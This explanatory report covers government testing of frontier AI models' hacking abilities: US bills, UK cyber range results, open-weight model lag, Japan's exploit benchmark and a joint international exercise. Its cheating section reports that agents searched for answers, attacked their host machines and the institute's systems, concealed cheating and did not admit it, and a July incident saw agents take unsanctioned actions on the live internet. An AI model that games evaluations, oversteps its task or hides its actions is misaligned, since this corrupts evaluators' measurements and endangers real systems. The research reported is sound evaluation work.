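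Six days later Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the White House. They asked that NIST's centre, DOE and the laboratories all have the capacity to test advanced models independently for serious national security risks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Their list of tests is the most specific in any of these proposals. It includes advanced cyber abilities, threats to critical infrastructure, chemical and biological threats, and techniques for escaping a test environment (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The senators also want universities, research organisations and qualified companies to run tests. The NSA and DARPA would mainly help with standards and testbeds for defensive AI.

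The letter is not binding. The administration could carry out much of it without a new law, because DOE already has the facilities and NIST's centre already has agreements with developers. It would need a new law to compel a developer to supply a model, and money from Congress to expand the testing significantly.

### What the proposals would pay for

In the United States, a law that authorises spending only permits it. Congress has to appropriate the money separately and often appropriates less, so the figures in these bills are upper limits or targets.

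The 2024 DOE bill would have authorised the largest sum, $12 billion over five years, with the fewest duties attached. Most of the money would have gone to computers, data and research. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the heaviest penalties of the DOE proposals, but it provides no money and has no clause letting the programme keep the fines. DOE would therefore have to pay for classified tests of every large model out of its existing budget.

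FedScoop reported that the June draft's $100 million for NIST's centre was an annual sum, so the draft would have allowed Congress to multiply the centre's budget by ten. Hashim and colleagues give no budget for any of the three December bills. The SAFE AI Act would probably cost the government the most, because it would need enough skilled evaluators to work inside every frontier company. Bills that rely on independent organisations are easier to fund because they can pass much of the cost to developers.

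DOE is also asking for more money, but for research. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has spent months making the case to Congress, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). That money would not pay for range trials unless Congress or DOE set some of it aside for them.

### Who should run the tests?

DOE has cleared staff, secure sites, powerful computers and long experience of testing weapons. For cyber tests, its main advantages are the cleared staff, the secure sites and the laboratories' industrial equipment. Computing power matters less, because running a frontier model in a range trial takes far less of it than training one, and a developer can supply it remotely unless the range is secret.

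The main objection to the Department of Energy is that it promotes AI. It describes the Genesis Mission as an effort to "secure technological leadership in the age of artificial intelligence". The mission depends on AI companies as partners, so a laboratory that reported a dangerous result could damage its department's biggest programme. But the Commerce Department has a similar conflict, since its job is to promote American business. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that NIST's centre is not independent of industry, because it relies on voluntary agreements and presents itself as industry's main contact in government.

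Congress has dealt with this kind of conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The laboratories stayed on the promoting side, which became part of DOE in 1977, and the new commission still hires them for technical work. Under a similar division for AI, a laboratory could host a range trial and report the score, while another body set the threshold and decided how to respond.

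NIST is a natural candidate to design the tests because it specialises in measurement, usually publishes its methods, and has a centre that already negotiates with developers. But it is small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of a requirement to test models before release depends on the centre's capacity to keep up with releases. The NSA knows more about real intrusions, but it works in secret and already both sets and applies the threshold under the executive order.

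Supporters of independent assessors think government is too slow. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs the FRONTIER Act, argues that the technology moves faster than any law and that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology argues instead that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

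Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to avoid reporting bad results. The regulator could reduce that problem by collecting the fees and choosing the evaluator itself. Access is also a problem. Chris Painter, who heads the testing organisation METR, told Congress in September that OpenAI tightly controls who can test its unreleased models. Nondisclosure agreements also limit what METR's researchers can discuss, though the researchers may publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks.

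One of Cantwell's aides suggested dividing the work by subject, according to Roll Call. Testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while third parties might be better placed to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Cyber range trials do not fit neatly into either category, because only those run on copies of secret networks need staff with security clearances.

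Several testers would need to coordinate, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not provide for this and does not mention NIST or the NSA. If it became law alongside the present arrangements, a developer could face DOE's compulsory tests, the NSA's classified benchmark and a request from NIST's centre before the same release, and nothing would prevent the three from repeating one another's work.

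## What have the United Kingdom's range trials found?

UK AISI has published the fullest record of frontier models attacking a government's cyber range. Nobody defended the networks in these trials. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did not complete the institute's main range in any of ten attempts. By the summer, two closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) had completed it in six and seven out of ten attempts, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had completed it once.

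### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The main range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four segments, or subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it, compared with about 12 hours for the longest of its separate hacking tasks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of those tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it warns that these estimates could be too high or too low. The same caution applies to the 20-hour figure, which is also an estimate.

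Cooling Tower, the second range, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Some sections are ordinary office IT, which can stop an attacker before it reaches anything industrial. Because Cooling Tower is a simulated network, unlike Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's working model of a water treatment plant, completing it does not show how real pumps or valves would behave under attack.

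Experts designed each range as a chain of machines, services and vulnerabilities. The agent starts with access to the network and has up to 100 million tokens to work through the chain. The institute reports how many steps the agent completes on average and how many attempts reach the end.

The tokens for each attempt are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would therefore cost about $850 in tokens. The institute probably spends far more on the staff who build the range and read the record of each attempt, which are costs an intruder would not have.

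### Results since early 2026

In early 2026 AISI reported on tests of seven language models on the two ranges. None completed either range. The older models had uneven numbers of attempts, according to the notes to a chart that AISI published in April. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had ten attempts each, with a cap of 10 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had fifteen attempts up to that cap but only five up to 100 million. Opus 4.6 and the models in the table below had ten full-length attempts each.

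| Model | Release | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Chart only | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Chart only | 3 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Fewer than Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Result published May 2026 | Chart only | 6 of 10 |
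| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The institute tested two checkpoints (snapshots) of the model. The first checkpoint solved 73 per cent of the institute's standalone expert-level tasks but completed only 30 per cent of its attempts on the range, where one obstacle can end an attempt.

Completed attempts account for most of the rise in the average from 16 steps to 22. Three full attempts make up 96 of the roughly 220 steps that the first checkpoint completed, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. That is only slightly more than the Opus 4.6 average of 16. Mythos Preview seems to have stalled in much the same part of the network as Opus 4.6, but it could often finish when it got past that part.

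GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two completions in ten attempts, based on the institute's announcement of 30 April. In its May post, AISI gives three in ten and does not explain the change. The difference hardly matters for comparing the two developers, because ten attempts are too few to distinguish a score of two from three.

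According to the same post, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The first checkpoint had got stuck in its IT sections, so that failure was little evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment. The later checkpoint must have got through both the IT and industrial sections.

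### Would more tokens help?

A failed attempt may mean that the agent could not find a way forward or merely that its tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues, who found that larger budgets raise scores, also examined whether agents on The Last Ones were still making progress when they reached the cap. For each model they calculated

g = (y₁₀₀ − y₅₀) / log₁₀ 2,

where y₅₀ and y₁₀₀ are the average percentages of the 32 steps that the agents had completed after 50 million and 100 million tokens. They treated a model as having levelled off if g was below 1.

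That test is strict for a range where each model had only five attempts, or 160 steps in total. One extra step in one attempt raises the average by 0.6 percentage points and gives a g of about 2. A model therefore counts as having levelled off only if none of its five attempts completes another step in the second half of the budget.

Two of the five models, Sonnet 4.5 and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, levelled off. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably could not get any further. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint reached a high average, though short of the full 32 steps. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at the cap, as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview had been in the institute's own trial. For those models, a score based on a budget of 100 million tokens is too low. A bigger budget might not help the later Mythos Preview checkpoint complete the attempts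 it failed, although five attempts are weak evidence for that.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, which matters because developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release. AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a lag of six to ten months for open models during most of 2025.

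GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, although it matched the stronger Opus 4.5 on the institute's separate tasks. Those tasks alone would have made DeepSeek's model look closer to the frontier than it was on the range.

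The institute considers its range results weaker evidence about the gap than its results on separate tasks, because it has many tasks and few ranges. It also cannot tell from the number of steps completed why an agent stalled. The agent might have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because a user could help an agent keep track of its plan by adding software that takes notes, while missing skill would probably require a better model.

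Kimi K3 came out in the same month as that estimate. It averaged 17 steps, close to the average for Opus 4.6, which is five months older. This fits the institute's estimate of the gap. Kimi K3 also completed the range once, which Opus 4.6 never did, but one success in ten could easily be luck and isn't enough to rank it above Opus 4.6.

UK AISI and CAISI report that the summer's most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, and that of the two strongest closed models, one finished the range in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. If the average refers to those two models, their seven failed attempts averaged about 22 steps.

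Later in July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 included range tests by the UK institute and five tests by the company. Anthropic concluded from all of this evidence that Opus 5 had stronger cyber abilities than Opus 4.8 but weaker ones than Mythos 5. Opus 5 had improved at finding software flaws but was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

AISI does not use its ranges to measure the speed of progress, because two ranges are too few. It instead uses its separate tasks to estimate the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time with 2.5 million tokens. The estimate for Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. The range results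 also rose sharply that spring, so both kinds of test show improvement, though they do not establish a common rate.

### What the undefended networks leave out

The ranges have no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and they lack the usual security software. They also contain a route to the goal that was put there deliberately. A real network might have no route to the goal, or it might have several that nobody planned.

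The missing alarms matter because current models might set them off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A noisy agent can complete The Last Ones but might lose its access within minutes at a company whose staff watch the network. Many small organisations have nobody watching, so the range resembles their networks more closely. The NCSC made its observation a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and later models may be quieter. The published scores do not measure noise, so they cannot be used to check whether this is the case.

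In April AISI announced that it would build ranges with active defenders and software that detects attacks on individual machines. It wanted more realism, but it also needed harder tests. If the best models can complete every undefended range, AISI can no longer use those ranges to tell which of them is most dangerous or how quickly they are improving. An average of 28.5 steps out of 32 leaves little room for the next model to do better.

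In July the institute's ranges still lacked these defences. Late that month its staff tested a new range against an existing one, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how they stopped after agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, but does not mention whether the new range had defenders. As of late October 2026, the list of posts on AISI's website showed no results from a defended range.

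The institute also plans to track how AI performs in penetration tests, in which an organisation pays specialists to attack its real systems. Those tests would include whatever defences the organisation has. However, networks differ between organisations and change over time, so the results would be harder to compare between models than range scores.

### Cheating in the cyber tests

A range score is only useful if the agent earned it by attacking the target network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, examines agents that looked for another way. It defines cheating as breaking the rules or leaving the scope of a task to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. Because the tests consist of hacking, whether an agent is cheating often depends on what it hacks. An agent whose task is to break into an imaginary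 company's server is cheating if it breaks into the computer that runs the test.

The researchers used a language model as a monitor. It read the full record of each run, including the agent's written reasoning where available, and labelled both individual actions and whole runs. They revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used examples they had found by hand to estimate how much cheating it missed. It probably still missed some, so the institute treats the rates as minimums.

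Every model tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted it to. The Decoder lists the rates from the study:

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models did not cheat more often. The institute thinks the details of how a developer trains a model have a large effect on how often it cheats. Some agents searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not targets, including the machine they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. One task had no solution because the testers had set it up wrongly. The agent tried to get into the institute's testing systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt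 did no damage, but the institute acknowledged that it could have worked against less secure systems.

These are rates of attempted cheating, so they do not mean that a tenth of the published successes are false. AISI says its staff read the records of the runs behind all its published results on models' abilities and know of no successful cheating in those results. Readers therefore have no reason to lower the range scores by a fixed amount. But this assurance depends on how well the reviewers recognise shortcuts, and a more capable model may find one they miss.

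Reviewers of a range trial should expect to find some cheating. The study does not give separate rates for the ranges, but if its overall rates applied there and attempts were independent, the chance of a model cheating in at least one of ten attempts would be 56 per cent for Mythos Preview (1 − 0.922¹⁰) and 78 per cent for GPT-5.4. Range attempts are also longer than most standalone tasks, which gives an agent more opportunities to cheat.

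Testers cannot replace this work by questioning the agent or reading its reasoning. When the researchers asked models about their behaviour, the models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question because it chooses when to do so. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

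Testers who find a case of cheating must then decide how to count it. Suppose an agent completes a range in six of ten attempts and cheats in one of the six. The score is five in ten if the testers count that attempt as a failure, five in nine if they exclude it, and six in ten if they never notice the cheating. METR (2026) faced this problem on a larger scale when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The UK institute cites that evaluation as an example of how cheating can undermine a measurement, and warns that pressure to work quickly could leave outside testers too little time for proper checks.

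### Access to unreleased models

Developers give the institute early access to their models voluntarily. The institute, which was founded as the AI Safety Institute, says that by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release. In September 2025 it described its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and in December it signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. It announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day that Microsoft's agreement with the American centre became public.

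Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions not available to the public, and internal security information, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The researchers also tried to bypass early versions of the company's safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found.

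The arrangement with Anthropic faltered in September 2026. The company released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, the *Financial Times* reported. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's account that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did receive the model. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist and saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration.

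Anthropic has not explained its decision publicly. One possible reason is the July incident, in which its Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. The company afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. But the incident would better explain a pause for all outside testers than a difference between British and American ones. A general American restriction cannot be the whole explanation either, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 even though a US government review had limited that model to selected American organisations.

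The relationship has not formally ended. The Cabinet Office told the *Financial Times* that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and the institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the end of September. The institute could still test Mythos 5.1 after release if Anthropic agreed, but by then the company would have made its main decisions about safeguards.

### Work with the NCSC and the American centre

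AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice for organisations. In 2025 they worked together on how people should report flaws in models' safeguards, and in spring 2026 they published joint guidance on how defenders can use frontier models. After the Mythos Preview trial, AISI recommended basic measures such as regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging. It referred readers to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protecting organisations against common attacks. This advice suits the evidence, since the trial showed that a model could take over a small network with weak security.

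The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. That year they jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and AISI published the results in November and December.

UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was different because the model was Chinese and already in public use. They published their findings four days before 27 July, the date by which its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights. This gave defenders some notice before anyone could download the model. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their usual cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models.

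Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached that level in 20 tasks on average.

Kimi K3 could not build a full attack on a modern browser engine, yet it completed The Last Ones once, taking over a simulated company. The range probably depends less on inventing difficult attacks than on finding known kinds of weakness and linking them together, which is also how many real intruders work. A government would have needed both the range to detect this ability and ExploitBench to see how far Kimi K3 lagged behind in building new attacks.

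Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network "is no longer confined to a small set of closed models". One completion in ten attempts supports that claim about what is possible, but does not show that Kimi K3 could do it reliably. Someone with the weights could keep trying for the cost of the computing, and Moonshot would have no way to stop them.

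## What can institutes in Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada and France test?

The government-backed AI institutes of Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada and France all took part in a joint test of AI agents in 2025. Only part of that test concerned hacking, and none of it used a cyber range or an unreleased model. Japan's institute has since run a demanding hacking benchmark on its own, using models that were already public. The UK's AI Security Institute is well ahead of these five. It builds its own cyber ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now solved the hardest one.

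### Japan's hacking tests

On 2 October 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute published results from ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that the American centre had used in July. The institute compared the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and concluded that the ability to write advanced attacks had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then Z.ai had released a successor, GLM-5.3, so the institute repeated the test and published a second report on 30 October. The 日本時事新聞 article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

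Each model got one attempt at each task, with up to 300 exchanges. To score, it had to write attack code and call a tool that ran the code and checked the effect. Each task was worth up to 16 points.

GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for the model it replaced. The staff read the records and found that it had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attack code it wrote in those tasks earned no points. They suspected the software that passes messages between the model and the test. They changed three of the software's settings at once, which sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message and explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. Then they ran both Chinese models again.

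| Model | Average before the change (of 16) | Average after | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at the middle level or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | Not rerun | 1 | 19 |

If the institute had published its first score, it would have told defenders that the new model was weaker than the old one. The corrected score for GLM-5.2 is 21.0 per cent of the maximum, close to the 21.4 per cent that the American centre reported in July, which suggests that the new settings were sound. Because the staff changed all three settings together, they could not tell which one had affected the score. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is also less reliable than it looks, because that model was not tested a second time.

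The number of attempts also affects the score. The American centre gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points, but it let the model try each task three times and kept the best result. If a model solves a task half the time, three attempts raise its chance of at least one success to 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³). The gap between 8.34 and 9.8 therefore need not reflect any disagreement about the model.

The rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is too large to explain this way. GLM-5.3 could run code of its choice in seven of its eight best tasks. Kimi K3, released a month earlier, had not managed that in any task.

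The institute was cautious about applying this result to real browsers. It ran V8 alone, without the sandbox that confines an attacker who has taken over one part of Chrome. The flaws were already public, so a model might have seen the solutions in training. The scoring tool confirms that an attack worked, but not that it used the intended flaw. The institute also warned that failing the test does not prove that a model lacks the ability, because users can give an open-weight model better tools or information than the testers did.

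Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679 in usage fees. Even a small institute can afford that, though a cyber range would also need staff to build and maintain it.

The institute wants companies to use such results when deciding which flaws to repair first. A company would check which weakness the model's code actually exploited, whether it runs the affected version of the software, and whether outsiders can reach that software. The institute calls this method AI-MEVIS and has not yet tested whether it improves companies' decisions. This is a sensible use for tests of released models, since a company can still patch its software.

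### Staff, partners and access in Japan

The Japanese institute has operated since February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body for computing skills and security. Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts the institute's staff at about 30, some of them part-time, compared with about 200 at UK AISI and about 60 each at the American centre and the European Commission's AI Office. It also explains that growth is difficult because AI specialists are scarce, civil service rules limit their pay, and the institute answers to many ministries with different rules for handling information.

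Japan's government has accepted that its AI Safety Institute is too small. In January 2026 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) described the institute's staff and budget as weak, and its safety and security functions as inadequate as a result, in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). A committee of the ruling party had proposed 60 staff, seconded from every ministry where necessary, with salaries above the civil service scale. Cabinet Office papers show that the committee also wanted the institute to strengthen its cyber evaluations and hire security specialists. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with the United Kingdom, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*.

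Until recently the institute mostly wrote guides for companies. In September 2025 it released an open-source evaluation tool that checks AI products against its safety guides. One quality the tool covers is robustness, which the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) defines as stable output when the input is hostile, garbled or wrong. A product could be robust in this sense and still be dangerous if an intruder used it. In March 2026 the institute was still only planning to build an environment for assessing the misuse of frontier models. It published its first ExploitBench report seven months later.

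The National Cybersecurity Office, the National Police Agency and the Ministry of Defense all belong to the group of ministries that oversees Japan's AI Safety Institute. They could tell the institute how real intrusions unfold, although their differing rules on handling information might make this harder.

Japan also has facilities that the institute might adapt, though they exist to train people rather than to score AI agents. IPA, the institute's host, runs an industrial cybersecurity centre where engineers from power companies and factories practise on model plants. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, one of the institute's five research partners, runs exercises called CYDER, in which government staff respond to attacks on simulated office networks.

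Access to models is a separate problem. The institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. Its annual report does not mention access to models before release, and five months after the signing it still said Japan needed to explore cooperation with companies on safety assessments.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview made the question more urgent. By early May 2026 the Japanese government was negotiating for access to the model and had ordered a review of its cybersecurity strategy, according to the OECD's *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026). Sakamaki's *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (2026) reports that later that month the government adopted Project YATA-Shield, a package that urged infrastructure operators, agencies and software vendors to defend themselves with advanced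 AI tools. By 5 June the government and some banks had access to Mythos, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

The purpose of this early access to a powerful, non-public model was to find flaws in Japanese systems before attackers did. That makes the recipients more like trusted partners under the American executive order than testers. A bank that uses a model to search its own software learns about that software without learning how often the model could complete an intrusion. It also may not get a version with the safeguards switched off. Foreign access can also be easily lost, as the American export controls on Mythos showed a week later.

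The government then gave the institute a larger role. A draft revision of the national AI plan, released on 19 June, called for it to do more to evaluate advanced models, according to Computer Weekly. The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the plan calls for work with foreign government agencies and AI developers.

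In November Japan's government announced a $63 million cybersecurity package. *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists better threat intelligence, faster incident response and a team that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities. Japan also plans to ask American AI companies for early access to their data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. That data would help Japanese defenders even if no developer lent the institute an unreleased model, but it would not let the institute check a developer's claims about what the model can do.

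### The 2025 joint exercise

A year before Japan's false start with GLM-5.3, the institutes jointly studied how much a test's settings can change its result. They belong to a network that nine countries and the European Commission launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

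The network's first joint exercise took place in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, in February 2025, which tested models in different languages. The third was the first to test AI agents. Singapore led the part on whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and UK AISI led the part on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

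Only UK AISI, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests. Canada, Korea and Kenya helped analyse the results. The United States, a founding member of the network, is not listed as a participant, although the exercise used the American centre's version of one of the benchmarks.

The tasks came from Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks of professional difficulty, and InterCode, which has 79 mostly easier ones. The agents were two open models, identified only as E and F. In the standard set-up, each agent had a command line, Python and ten attempts at every task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

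| Result | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode success rate (at a temperature of 1.0) | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Cybench success rate (at a temperature of 1.0) | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Failed Cybench attempts that ran out of tokens | About 81% | 19% |
| InterCode tasks solved in some attempts but not in others | 49% | 57% |

To separate the effects, the analysts used a statistical model of the number of successes in each set of attempts. The model allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and between the two benchmarks, and estimated how much each setting raised or lowered the chance of success. The choice of benchmark mattered most by far. Two institutes that tested the same agent on different benchmarks could correctly report success rates of 10 and 68 per cent.

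Chance also affected the results. About half of the InterCode tasks had mixed results over ten attempts, so an institute that ran each task once would get a partly different list of solved tasks each time it repeated the test. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This supports using five or more attempts for short tasks, which are easy to repeat. It does not show that five attempts are enough for a range, where a single attempt covers a whole intrusion and there may be only one or two ranges to average over.

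The token results show why testers need to look at how an attempt failed. Model F tended to give up early, while Model E usually used up its budget on failed Cybench tasks. When the testers doubled the budget to 5 million tokens, Model E solved almost no extra tasks. They also worked out the results for smaller budgets by counting only the successes that the agent had reached within the smaller limit. On both benchmarks the gains had tailed off before 1 million tokens, and Model E was using the rest unproductively.

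That finding is already dated. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain much more from larger budgets. Seah and colleagues had warned that a limit that was harmless for their two models could hold back better ones. They recommend checking where a comparable model stops improving before setting a limit.

The testers set the same temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for both models, but the test conditions still differed because other settings that limit randomness were not the same. Model F chose each token from at most 64 candidates, while Model E had no such limit. According to the detailed analysis, higher temperatures worsened Model E's results and hardly affected Model F's, which fits this difference. The exercise's summary names the models the other way round, probably by mistake.

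Removing a tool had less effect than the testers expected. When they took away the Python tool, the agents ran Python from the command line instead. Success rates fell only slightly, but on InterCode Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. An institute that reported only success rates would miss this increase in token use. Under a tight token limit, the same change could turn many successes into failures.

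Some failures were due to the testers' setup. The agents met faults in the virtual machines, such as missing files, on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a more capable agent might have found, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do. On a range, a similar fault near the start could spoil the rest of the test.

These results make it harder to compare scores across countries. Testers can give every model the same settings, which is simple to repeat but may suit one model better than another, or they can look for the settings that suit each model best. Seah and colleagues recommend the second approach, with a quick trial on a few representative tasks before the full test. Japan's experience supports this recommendation, because GLM-5.3 produced almost no output under the settings that gave GLM-5.2 a score of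 2.80. However, a well-staffed institute can spend longer on tuning and will then report higher scores for the same model. Institutes that tune their tests would therefore need to publish the settings they chose and how much effort they put into finding them, along with the number of attempts and the margin of error.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since turned some of this experience into written guidance. It met again in Seoul in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, and published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that July. Shared methods would let a small institute reuse the work of a larger one, but would not give it a target network or early access to a model.

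### Korea

Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. The safety institute has a firmer legal basis than the American centre because Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such a body.

In the joint exercise, Korean researchers helped to analyse the hacking results but did not run those tests. They ran their own variations of the tests on fraud and leaks. This is evidence that they can run an agent test and interpret a cyber benchmark, two of the skills a range trial needs. The exercise does not show whether the institute has its own range or early access to models.

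### Singapore

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had started two years earlier with S$50 million of public money. In the joint exercise, Singapore ran the standard tests on fraud and leaks with its own software, Moonshot, wrote the guides for the human markers and led the analysis of results in nine languages.

These tests checked whether an agent would do something harmful, not whether it could break into a network. The agents' tools only simulated actions such as sending money, which prevented real harm but made the tests less realistic. Marking was harder than on a cyber range because people often disagree about whether an answer was safe. The Canadian team found that AI models used as markers disagreed with human markers on about a quarter of the Farsi tasks.

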